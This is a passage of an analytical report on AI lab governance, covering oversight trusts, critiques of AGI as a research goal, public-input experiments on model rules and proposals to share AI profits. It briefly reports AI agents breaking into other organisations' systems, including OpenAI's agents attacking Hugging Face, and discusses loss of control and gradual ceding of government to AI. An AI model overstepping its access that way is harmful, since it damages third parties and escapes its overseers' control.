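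A fair test would be a case where people charged with protecting the mission overruled a company's managers on something valuable, and the decision lasted. Several broken promises support the critics. OpenAI abandoned its profit caps, xAI abandoned its public benefit status, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The trust gained the right to elect four directors that same month. Anthropic's policy at the time required the board to consult the trust about changes, but any objection the trustees may have made did not stop this one.

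Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is evidence on the other side, because it shows that founders can keep a promise under pressure. It doesn't show that the trust would make them do so, since the managers themselves wanted to refuse. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists a federal ruling of 27 August that the "supply chain risk" label was unlawful retaliation, so the refusal may have done the company less harm than it first seemed to. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes expensive.

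Older companies suggest that the absolute rule is wrong. A foundation has long held most of the votes in the drugmaker Novo Nordisk with little more than a quarter of its capital, and in 2025 it forced out much of the board because it wanted faster change in a struggling business. This is evidence that a foundation can keep and use control, but it is little evidence of whether one would give up profit. Neither Novo Nordisk nor the New York Times has had to raise anywhere near as much capital as a frontier lab.

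OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control comes closest to being a profitable decision that a lab's structure has stopped. Investors wanted the plan and the nonprofit's board backed it, but it failed because OpenAI was a charity, which gave two elected attorneys general the authority to object. They won less than *Not For Private Gain* had asked for, but the OpenAI Foundation still appoints the company's board. The directors who acted alone in 2023 had more formal power over the company than the attorneys general did, yet they lost within four days.

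Anthropic's mission has no such public enforcer. If the founders and the trustees disagree, the outcome depends on a director whom both had to accept and on employees whose work is at stake. An early disagreement could come in January, when Anthropic intends to begin the training run it postponed. If the founders judged the company's safety work good enough to go ahead, the trust's directors did not, and the run stayed on hold, that would show that the trust works.

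## Whether AGI is the right goal, and who should decide

A foundation or trust can at best hold a lab to the mission its founders wrote, but it can't show that they chose the right mission or were entitled to choose it for everyone else. Some researchers think AGI is a poor goal for science. Campaigners for accountability argue that talk of AGI excuses what companies are doing now, and some political theorists want the public to decide whether anyone should pursue AGI. These objections are independent, so someone could think AGI is a perfectly clear goal and still want a say in whether to build it.

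### AGI as a research goal

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) makes the scientific objection in the most detail. Two of its sixteen authors work at Google and two at Hugging Face, so the objection comes partly from inside the industry. The paper describes six "traps", or obstacles to choosing good goals, and argues that talk of AGI makes each one worse.

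Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call one trap the illusion of consensus, in which people who use the same word assume they want the same thing. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by the work it can do, but OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition by profit, under which AGI arrives when OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't object to disagreement itself. Researchers also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, but they know it and argue about it openly. The September 2026 quarrel over whether AGI had arrived is a good example of the trap, because the people announcing it gave no definition.

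A vague goal also encourages bad science, because nobody can refute a claim that has no precise meaning. Researchers may use a test that doesn't measure what they say it measures, as when they describe a model that links objects to their visual context as having "imagination". They may present an engineering result, such as a higher score, as a scientific finding without stating any hypothesis that could have failed. Or they may notice a pattern while exploring their data and then write it up as though they had set out to test for it.

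The third trap is to treat a goal as purely technical when it depends on values. Calling a system intelligent partly involves judging which abilities are worth having, much as calling a person healthy involves judging how people ought to be. Mathematical definitions of "universal intelligence" leave that judgment unstated.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the term "goal lottery" for cases where a goal wins because of money, fashion or luck. Their examples include chasing top benchmark scores, which earn researchers money and reputation even when the benchmark reveals little about how a model performs in use. They are also wary of the ARC benchmarks, which were meant to make AI research less uniform but in their view gave researchers one more score to chase. Astra's two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a headline score can depend on how the test is run.

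Their account of the history of deep learning, the method behind today's models, supports their case less well. Researchers neglected deep learning for decades while the industry invested heavily in expert systems, which followed hand-written rules in narrow fields. Deep learning revived partly because the available hardware happened to suit it. This is a good reason to fund several approaches at once, but here the more general method eventually did better than the specialised one.

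The fifth trap, generality debt, is named after technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create more work later. A developer who promises a system that can do anything can put off deciding what it should do and for whom. "General" might mean that a system handles many tasks, copes with unfamiliar data or accepts many kinds of input, and most papers don't specify which. Testing is also harder when developers advertise a system for every environment, because engineers normally test a product under the conditions in which people will use it.

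The last trap is exclusion. Companies developing AGI expect it to affect everyone, but few of the people affected help set the goal. Other disciplines also have too little influence, including psychology, where researchers have studied intelligence for generations. Even top universities have only a fraction of the companies' computing power, so the companies decide what the field works on.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and involve more communities and disciplines in choosing them. For example, they would spread computing power over a range of projects rather than use most of it for AGI. If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and every frontier lab would say it already has it.

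Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also consider keeping the goal and defining it better. Researchers at Google DeepMind, for example, proposed levels of AGI in 2023, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. The critics concede that such efforts might avoid some of the traps. They still want to drop the goal, because people like AGI as a single vision for the whole field, which leaves less room for other goals. They also think people now attach so many hopes and fears to the term that even a careful definition could not stop the hype.

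A stronger reply for the labs is that general systems have produced specific benefits. According to Pachocki, OpenAI's recent language model has begun to resolve open mathematical problems. If so, a developer can sometimes build a general system first and find valuable uses for it later, which proponents of the generality-debt argument consider unwise. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since experts can check whether a proof is correct. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot has taught a child well or given sound advice to somebody in distress. In such cases, the developer still has to decide what counts as success, so the objection still largely applies.

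### Whether talk of AGI shields companies from scrutiny

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry's power, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". If a future system will solve climate change, the emissions from today's data centres seem justified. The institute cites Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change without AI. Somebody could likewise argue that governments needn't fund science if AI will soon make the discoveries. People who promised technical fixes in the past had to explain how the technology would solve the problem, but people who promise AGI give no such explanation.

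AI Now also thinks the promise makes AI seem inevitable. If another company will build AGI whenever one declines to, governments have an excuse to neglect the effects of existing systems. Meanwhile, investors keep paying for computing power because the breakthrough always seems close. The institute cites as a precedent the Strategic Computing Initiative, which the Reagan administration started in the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan. The programme cost a billion dollars and failed to meet its own goals.

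In this account, people who know a field from working in it lose influence. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, and parents have had to fight facial recognition in schools. AGI forecasters usually treat workers as people the change will happen to, even though workers know their own jobs better than the forecasters do. In an example AI Now gives, researchers announced in *Nature* that an automated laboratory had discovered more than forty new materials, and two materials chemists soon found systematic errors in the work.

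*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by the European research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, reaches a similar conclusion with a more philosophical argument. AlgorithmWatch says it takes long-term risks seriously but objects to how others reason about them. It mainly criticizes longtermism, the view that the far-future effects of our actions should dominate our decisions. Many longtermists multiply the value of an outcome by its probability, and AlgorithmWatch thinks the result is far less precise than it appears.

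As an invented example, suppose a trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives. A research programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth a million lives, more than a hospital that is certain to save 100,000. But if the programme lowers the risk by only one in a billion, it is worth 1,000 lives, far fewer than the hospital saves. Nobody can measure which probability is right. AlgorithmWatch adds that this kind of calculation leaves out rights and dignity, which don't fit into it, and favours dangers that are easy to model. It gives less attention to a slower route to disaster, in which human rights abuses weaken democracies until they can no longer respond to a crisis.

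This is a sound criticism of some longtermist arguments, but it doesn't refute the worry about AI. About eight billion people are alive today, so even a 1% chance of extinction would mean 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Someone who thinks the risk is that high, and near, doesn't need longtermism to worry about it. AlgorithmWatch could reasonably answer that the 1% is a guess, since estimates of such risks come from asking experts about something that has never happened.

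AlgorithmWatch also argues that extinction is a comfortable subject for companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't. This argument became less plausible in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That failure of control harmed another company, and OpenAI paused training and faced a Senate inquiry. The case also doesn't fit very well into the old distinction between speculative risks and present harms.

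### The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety

People who work on bias, surveillance, labour and similar harms often call their field AI ethics, while those who work mainly on the danger of losing control of very capable systems call theirs AI safety. The two groups have long quarrelled, and the quarrel got worse in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers objected that the letter dwelt on speculative dangers and overlooked the harm the industry was already doing.

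*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints that the AI ethics and AI safety camps make about each other, while warning that the two camps are partly stereotypes. Critics from the ethics side say that safety researchers are too alike in background to speak for humanity, have conflicts of interest, and draw money and regulators' attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. Safety researchers reply that their critics dismiss catastrophic risk with insults rather than arguments, and that if the risk is real, it is futile to work only on present harms while a catastrophe approaches.

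Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres take the ethical case against AGI furthest. They trace the pursuit of AGI to TESCREAL, their acronym for transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four other overlapping movements, which they connect with eugenics. This history may help explain why AGI appeals to the people who fund and build it, but it doesn't show that their beliefs are false. Whether developers can lose control of an AI system, for example, depends on the system and its safeguards. Some defenders of the safety researchers also complain that the label lumps together quite different ideas.

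According to Bristow and colleagues, much of the disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. Safety researchers tend to think it will eventually be possible to build agents that nobody can control, while their critics consider the chance negligible in the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to those who are worst off. Still, both sides think companies usually don't take responsibility seriously enough, and they support many of the same regulations.

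Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, set out to describe a symmetrical feud but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He says he belongs mostly to the safety camp, so he may notice attacks from the ethics camp more readily than attacks from his own. He also objects to calling the fields "near-term" and "long-term", because many experts had come to expect the decisive advances within a few years.

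Critics who complain that safety takes attention from ethics assume that the total amount of attention is fixed. Häggström points out that worry about one danger could instead make people take AI's effects more seriously in general, which might benefit ethics. He cites a review of the months after the 2023 open letters, which found that attention to ethics rose, though many other things also changed in those months.

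Hoes and Gilardi (2025) have since provided better evidence by testing the complaint directly. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with, according to the Zurich digital research initiative DIZH, more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read different accounts of AI's risks, and even those who read dramatic warnings stayed highly concerned about existing problems. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that the debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

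These experiments tested what the public worries about. Ethics could still lose out in foundations and parliaments, which have limited money and time. AlgorithmWatch cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, had spent on AI safety, but the figure doesn't show that the funder would otherwise have spent any of it on ethics. Many measures serve both safety and ethics. An outside auditor with access to a company's records can look for discrimination as well as for signs that a model is deceiving its testers.

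### What the results of 2026 change

Some criticism from 2025 depended on a low opinion of the technology. The AI Now Institute wrote that the mythology of AGI hid the shallowness of existing models, and it dismissed the FrontierMath benchmark as a narrow test of closed-ended questions. It also cited a survey of nearly five hundred AI researchers, 76% of whom thought scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

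The survey may yet prove right, since nobody has shown that Astra or any other model is AGI. The claim that these systems are shallow has held up less well. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, and models have begun to resolve open problems, so it is hard to maintain that they only remix what people have already written, at least in mathematics. It is also hard to treat loss of control as a marketing story when OpenAI and Anthropic have both admitted that their agents broke into other organisations' systems.

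AI Now's point about proxies still holds. A high score in mathematics does not mean that a model will cure cancer, and Astra failed more than half of the tasks in a benchmark of workflow automation. The results also don't resolve the complaints about who profits, who bears the burdens and whose expertise counts, and more capable models don't mean that the public has agreed to the goal. If anything, the case for a public vote is stronger now, because AGI looks less like a myth and might soon change how most people work.

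### Whether the public should give permission

Lazar and Pascal (2024) argue in *AGI and Democracy* that the public should decide whether to allow anyone to pursue AGI before deciding how companies may build it. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alex Pascal worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. They reason that people in a democracy govern together as equals, and that AGI could disrupt their economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention. Yet a few people at a few companies are deciding on their own whether to build it. Most public debate is about guardrails, which limit how companies build AGI, rather than whether they should be allowed to.

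An obvious objection is that democracies don't usually vote on inventions. There was no referendum on the internet, for example, and companies in a free country may develop lawful products without asking permission. Voters can also elect governments that would restrict AI, though so far governments have mostly encouraged it. AI Now notes that both the Biden and the Trump administrations helped American companies to race towards AGI.

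The reply holds if AGI is just another product, because the ordinary rules would then be enough. But the labs claim that AGI will transform almost everything, and a company that believes this can't consistently ask for the freedom of an ordinary software firm. Electing a government that favours AI is also weak evidence of consent, because elections are decided on many issues at once. The White House accord of September 2026 dealt with controls inside the companies and took their goal for granted.

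Lazar and Pascal use human cloning to show that societies can refuse a technology. The comparison counts against the idea that AGI is inevitable, but it is otherwise not very close, because no country expected a ban on cloning to put it behind its rivals economically or militarily. Governments do fear this with AGI, so a public that votes against it may only leave the decision to another country's companies. A national vote also excludes most of the people AGI would affect, a problem Ben Goertzel's proposed global constitution for AGI tries to address.

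Lazar and Pascal think AGI could end democracy even if the public approved of it and the labs made it safe and obedient. A system that does cognitive work better than most people would probably also be better at many tasks of government. Officials would have good reason to let it carry out policies, then choose which problems to tackle, and finally set priorities for society. People would give up power gradually, through sensible steps, without any machine rebelling. Lazar and Pascal doubt that human supervisors would prevent this, because decades of research on automation suggest that people who only watch a machine are bad at intervening at the critical moment.

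This argument moves rather quickly from competence to authority. A system might draft a better budget than any civil servant, but whether to spend more on schools or hospitals is partly a question of what people value, and being clever doesn't entitle anyone to settle it. The danger is that busy officials will forget this distinction. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (Lazar and Cuéllar, 2025) takes a more mixed view, arguing that AI agents could either worsen or relieve the pressures on already weak democracies.

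In their essay of 30 November, Altman and Brockman accept part of this concern. They want to limit how far AI exceeds human understanding so that people stay in control. But they propose that developers agree on the limits among themselves. Lazar and Pascal would object that people with no vote on the limits do not really control them.

### Citizens' assemblies

If the public is to decide, one option is a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose its members by lottery so that the group resembles the population. Over several days or weekends, the members hear experts and advocates on different sides, discuss what they have heard and vote on recommendations. A poll, by contrast, records what people think before they have learned much about the subject, and a general election covers too many issues to settle this one. A government may promise to respond to the assembly's recommendations, but it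 usually keeps the final say.

An assembly is better suited than most methods to the question of whether to build AGI, because its members have time to learn about a difficult subject and can recommend that nobody build it. But the result depends heavily on the organisers, who pick the experts and word the question, and people who did not take part may see no reason to accept it.

Some governments are making such exercises more permanent. Harvard's Ash Center, which published Lazar and Pascal, calls Engaged California the first state-run deliberation programme in the United States and reports that a new state law is meant to make it last. A permanent programme could revisit AI as the technology changes, which a single assembly cannot do. OpenAI and Anthropic are also based in California, so its legislature has more power than most to act on residents' recommendations.

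### Anthropic's public constitution

The labs have tried a different kind of public input, on how their models behave. Anthropic trains its models partly with a constitution, a list of principles. One model compares two answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the model in training learns from those choices. Anthropic employees compiled the original list. In 2023, the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand Americans to write another. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) quotes the invitation, "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!"

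Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment in detail. A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the American population in age, gender, income and region. The team accepted only people who had read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials without this filter had submitted a lot of confused statements. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, which seems to be the number per statement.)

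The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that it judged to be duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. To find principles that both groups could accept, the team multiplied the groups' rates of agreement:

score of a statement = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

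A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to get into the constitution. If everyone in one group and 72% of the other agree, the score is 0.72 and the statement fails. If 86% of each group agree, the score is about 0.74 and it passes, although average agreement across the two groups is 86% in both cases. The formula protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also excludes the most contested questions. Participants proposed one statement that the AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare, but neither passed.

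The team based the cut-off on Anthropic's constitution rather than on public opinion. It wanted the public constitution to contain the same number of distinct ideas, 95, because it worried that a very different document might not work in training.

About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and it more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid. Anthropic trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. Their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics differed by less than half a percentage point. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution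 declined to answer.

These results are encouraging for a first attempt because they show that ordinary people can write rules for a model without making it less capable. But the team had no direct way to measure how faithfully the model followed those rules. The participants also didn't decide what the model should do when two principles conflict, which is often the hardest part of writing a constitution.

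The experiment had little effect on Anthropic's product. According to Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, Claude at the time still relied on the constitution written by employees. The company later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. Anthropic and its partner chose the participants, the moderation rules and the wording of the final principles, and Anthropic alone decided what to do with the result. The company published a long list of these judgment calls. It also admitted that its researchers might not have managed the training without close help from the method's inventors, so a public body would find it hard to repeat the exercise without a lab.

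### OpenAI's collective alignment

In 2023, OpenAI gave grants for experiments in democratic input, but funding them didn't oblige the company to follow the results. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted to consider much broader public input in future versions of the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. It was already running pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

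OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports on a fuller trial. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, all of them able to read English and a third of them in the United States. Each saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. They didn't read the Model Spec itself. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

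The 80% agreement is only weak evidence that the public endorses the Spec. If the figure counts pairs of answers, as OpenAI's reference to "pairwise preferences" suggests, random rankings would agree half the time. The result also depends on how GPT-5 interprets the Spec, which is a rather loose document. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, which may partly explain why it agreed with the participants.

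OpenAI tried two methods of turning the disagreements into proposals. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes. The researcher picked up things that the model missed, such as how participants wanted AI to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a person can't read responses from millions of people.

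OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring some and rejecting others on grounds of principle or practicality. They had a fair reason not to follow the participants automatically, because someone judging a single political message may not consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. But OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. It lists this among the trial's limitations, along with doubts about whether a heavily automated process would seem legitimate.

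This trial had a more direct effect than Anthropic's because OpenAI used it to revise the rules for its products. The company still describes collective alignment as one way to keep humanity in control of how AI is used and how it behaves. That overstates the public's control, since OpenAI can set aside the survey's results.

### Influence over behaviour and influence over building

Participants in both experiments were asked how a chatbot should behave, but not whether the company should build a more powerful one. Anthropic invited people to pick rules for "our AI Chatbot", which assumed that the chatbot would exist. A participant could have written on Polis that nobody should develop AGI, but the moderators could reasonably have removed the statement as irrelevant, because a principle for choosing between two answers can't stop a company from training a model.

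Lazar and Pascal anticipated this when they wrote that "democratic inputs are not the same as democratic control". Whoever invites the input decides which questions are open for discussion. Their example is training data, where the public's interests will sometimes conflict with the investors', and they expect the investors to win. Even within the Model Spec, OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt changes to the rules at the top of its hierarchy, so participants had the least influence over the most important rules.

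Public influence over how a chatbot behaves is still worth having. Hundreds of millions of people may get the same default answer about a disputed subject, and a few employees shouldn't choose that answer alone. Consulting the public could also reveal mistakes that a company's staff would miss. But a lab that asks people how its chatbot should behave can't cite their participation as evidence that they approve of AGI.

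The public can decide whether anyone builds AGI only if somebody with legal power over the labs asks the question before training begins and is prepared to accept a no. A legislature could do this itself, or ask a citizens' assembly for a recommendation and debate the answer. Amodei's proposal to let public agencies block training would give officials part of the necessary power, but they would use it to judge whether a model is safe, and people might not want even a safe AGI.

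People might also say yes to AGI. Many would accept considerable disruption for a cure for a disease that runs in their family. Lazar and Pascal accept that a democracy could choose AGI, in which case they want a publicly funded alternative to the companies' research. But a vote would have little effect if the labs had already finished the work. OpenAI thinks that AI systems may be doing a significant part of its research by March 2028. A legislature that starts in January 2027 would have about fourteen months before then to organise an assembly, hear its recommendations and pass a law.

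## Sharing the financial gains with the public

The labs promise that AGI will benefit everyone, but critics say the labs have no mechanism for keeping that promise. A company's profits go to its shareholders unless a contract, charter or law directs them elsewhere.

Labs and their critics often mean different things by "benefit". When Altman talks about giving everyone a personal AGI, he means cheap access to a very capable system. A claim on profits pays people whether or not they use the product. Suppose a translator loses most of her work to a chatbot. Access lets her use the same chatbot, at a price the company may raise next year, while a claim on profits would also replace a little of her lost income.

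Access may still be worth more than the critics allow. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the postwar United States had kept about 2% of the value their innovations created, while most of the rest went to consumers. Something similar could happen with AI if the labs keep competing on price. But most people live on wages, and cheap products do little for someone who no longer earns any. In a June essay quoted in Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Amodei wrote that a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour would probably leave many workers needing long-term income support. Taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains could pay for it.

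### Who uses AI and who owns it

Microsoft estimated that in late 2025 about a quarter of working-age people in the global North used generative AI, compared with about one in seven in the global South. Ownership is much more unequal than use. According to a summary of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the eight richest Americans own more than $2.9 trillion, more than the poorest 59% of households combined. All eight have interests in AI, but the figure overstates their gains from it because it includes fortunes that began in other businesses, such as Elon Musk's in electric cars.

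*Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that AI already benefits most Americans and cites a report on retirement savings. The argument has some merit. Nvidia alone made up 8% of the S&P 500 share index in October, according to Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?*, and tens of millions of people have savings that follow the index. When Nvidia's shares began to fall in November, the economist Justin Wolfers put the early loss to American households at about $240 billion, an average of nearly $2,000 each. But the richest tenth of households own well over four-fifths of household-owned stock, so a typical household lost far less than the average and would gain far less from a boom.

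Some countries are much better placed than others to own a share of AI. Hill and Menke list the largest sovereign wealth funds, which hold state-owned investments for a country's citizens, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Norway has $2.2 trillion for a population less than 2% of America's, China has about $3.5 trillion in two funds, and Kuwait, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates have nearly $1 trillion each. Most poor countries have nothing comparable, though these figures only show who can afford to buy AI shares, not who receives the profits.

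### The Windfall Clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause in 2020, when no AI company was earning extreme profits. A company that adopts it makes a binding promise to give away part of its profits if they ever reach a level that only a breakthrough in AI could explain. That level depends on the size of the world economy, and the company's obligation rises in steps as its profits grow, like income tax.

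Under a hypothetical schedule, a company would owe nothing on annual profits up to 1% of world output, and 20% on profits between 1% and 10%. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the threshold would be $1.2 trillion, more than any company has ever earned in a year. A company with profits of $3 trillion would owe 20% of $1.8 trillion, or $360 billion.

The clause's timing is clever because a company gives up little by signing early, when it probably won't be the one that earns a windfall. Sharing the windfall may also weaken the incentive to race. But the company owes money only once it has become one of the richest institutions in history, and by then it has an enormous incentive to move its profits to a subsidiary or renegotiate. OpenAI made a similar promise with its profit caps, which it later abandoned.

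The clause could also fail to capture any of the gains. Under the hypothetical schedule, ten companies that each earned $1 trillion would owe nothing, even though their combined earnings would exceed 8% of world output. A lower threshold would cover them, but fewer companies would sign.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have offered

In April 2026 OpenAI published *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which proposes a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI brings. The proposal is a recommendation to government and doesn't oblige OpenAI to contribute any shares.

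OpenAI became more specific in private talks with White House officials. After more than a year of these talks, the company discussed donating between 1% and 5% of its equity, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported on the 5% figure and the conflict of interest such a stake could create for a government that also regulates the company. Altman suggested that the other leading AI companies contribute a similar stake, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

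At OpenAI's spring valuation of about $850 billion, 5% of the company is worth $42.5 billion, enough for a single payment of roughly $124 to each American. If Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also gave 5%, Hill and Menke put the total at about $800 billion. They calculate that the government could raise $1.4 trillion over ten years by selling a tenth of the shares each year, if share prices rose by 10% annually. This would empty the fund, and they would prefer a permanent one that keeps its capital, as Norway's does.

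The labs may have other reasons to want the government as a shareholder. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may be seeking protection against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. This is a guess about their motives, but a shareholder that can make laws would be useful to them.

In October, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at November's offer price. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that the stake could grow by another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic says that the fund and the pledges from its founders and employees will together devote about 20% of its shares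 to the public good.

The public would have no right to any of this money. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. It might give to charities or pay "specific populations" directly, but as of October, Anthropic had not said who would decide. David Sacks, a former technology adviser to Trump, wrote that whether the arrangement serves the public good "remains to be seen". Musk recommended giving the shares directly to the public and said he would do so himself, but did not explain how.

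### How the Sanders bill would work

Sanders wants to replace such offers with a legal claim. On 18 June 2026 he introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It would apply to companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, computing infrastructure such as chips, very large AI models or advanced robotics. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have 90 days to split off their AI business, and the tax would apply only to that business.

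A company would pay the tax in newly issued shares. *An End to AI Competition?*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, gives an example. A company with 100 shares creates another 100 and gives them to the Treasury, which then owns half the company. An investor who had 10 of the original shares still has 10, but their stake falls from 10% to 5%.

Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, which is somewhat misleading. Under the U.S. Senate text, a company that later issues more shares must give the state enough new shares to keep its stake at half. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, the state owns half, and the company raises $10 billion by selling shares to new investors. The company is now worth $110 billion, of which the state owns $55 billion and the new investors $10 billion. The old private shareholders are left with $45 billion, down from $50 billion.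 In effect, they have paid the state half of what the company raised. This would make scaling considerably more expensive for labs that finance it by selling shares or pay their staff partly in stock.

The threshold is also abrupt. A company with $199 million in AI revenue owes nothing, while one with $201 million owes half its equity.

### What the fund would pay

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. The fund would own half of each company, so this implies that the companies are worth about $14 trillion in total. The bill would allow Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value each year, less running costs. Before those costs, that is $350 billion a year, or about $1,020 for each of some 343 million Americans.

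The table shows the effect of a fall in valuations and, for comparison, the same 5% payout from the fund that Altman has suggested. The last column gives the total dividends the companies would have to pay all shareholders for the fund to receive its 5% in cash.

| Fund | Value | 5% a year | For each American | Total dividends needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders, June valuations | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 | $700 billion |
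| Sanders, valuations halved | $3.5 trillion | $175 billion | $510 | $350 billion |
| Altman, 5% of six companies | $800 billion | $40 billion | $117 | $800 billion |

The payout would fall gradually because the bill uses the average of the fund's month-end values. If share prices halved in the middle of a year, the average would be $5.25 trillion and each American's payout would be about $765, then $510 the next year.

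Falls of this kind are possible. Nvidia lost $1.5 trillion in value in under two weeks in November, by the Financial Times' count, before a rebound recovered much of it. A fund that owned half of Nvidia would have lost $750 billion, more than a tenth of the fund's supposed value, on one company. The federal government has already had a similar experience with the chipmaker Intel. It bought 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion in 2025, and a rally raised the stake's value to as much as $61 billion before a selloff cut it to roughly $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

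Sanders replies that the public cannot lose money on shares it got for nothing. "We're not buying it. We're getting it," he said, as quoted in Munis (2026), *‘Make AI work for ordinary people’*. The Treasury would indeed lose no purchase price, but people who had come to rely on the payment would still lose income if it fell. Alaska's oil-based fund, which he cites as a model, paid residents $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,312 in 2023. That fund also holds about $120,000 per resident, while $7 trillion comes to about $20,000 per American.

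A more immediate problem is finding the cash for payouts. The fund can't be forced to sell shares to make them, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends, but many AI companies don't make a profit. Anthropic said it was profitable on an adjusted basis in the third quarter of 2026, but a 5% dividend on a company worth $1.5 trillion would cost $75 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at an annual rate, which wouldn't cover the dividend even if the company had no costs.

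Private shareholders would also receive a dollar in dividends for every dollar the public received. The bill does not guarantee direct payments to the public, because Congress could divide the money between those payments and health care, education, housing and the environment in whatever proportions it liked.

### Control through shares

Sanders wants the public to gain control at least as much as money. He told reporters that it should have "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful developments. The bill gives the fund's votes to an Independent Commission for Democratic AI, whose seven members the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Members serve for five years and may not own AI stock, and no more than four may belong to the same party. The commission would elect as many directors to each company's board as its shares allow. Those directors could put workers' welfare, public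 safety or the environment ahead of profit without risking a shareholder lawsuit.

With exactly half of the votes, the commission could generally block a proposal but not pass one alone. It would also gain a share in the special voting rights that founders use to keep control, because the state must receive half of every class of stock. Read literally, this rule would require Anthropic to issue the state a second Class F share, equal to the one the founders hold, and a second Class T share, equal to the trust's.

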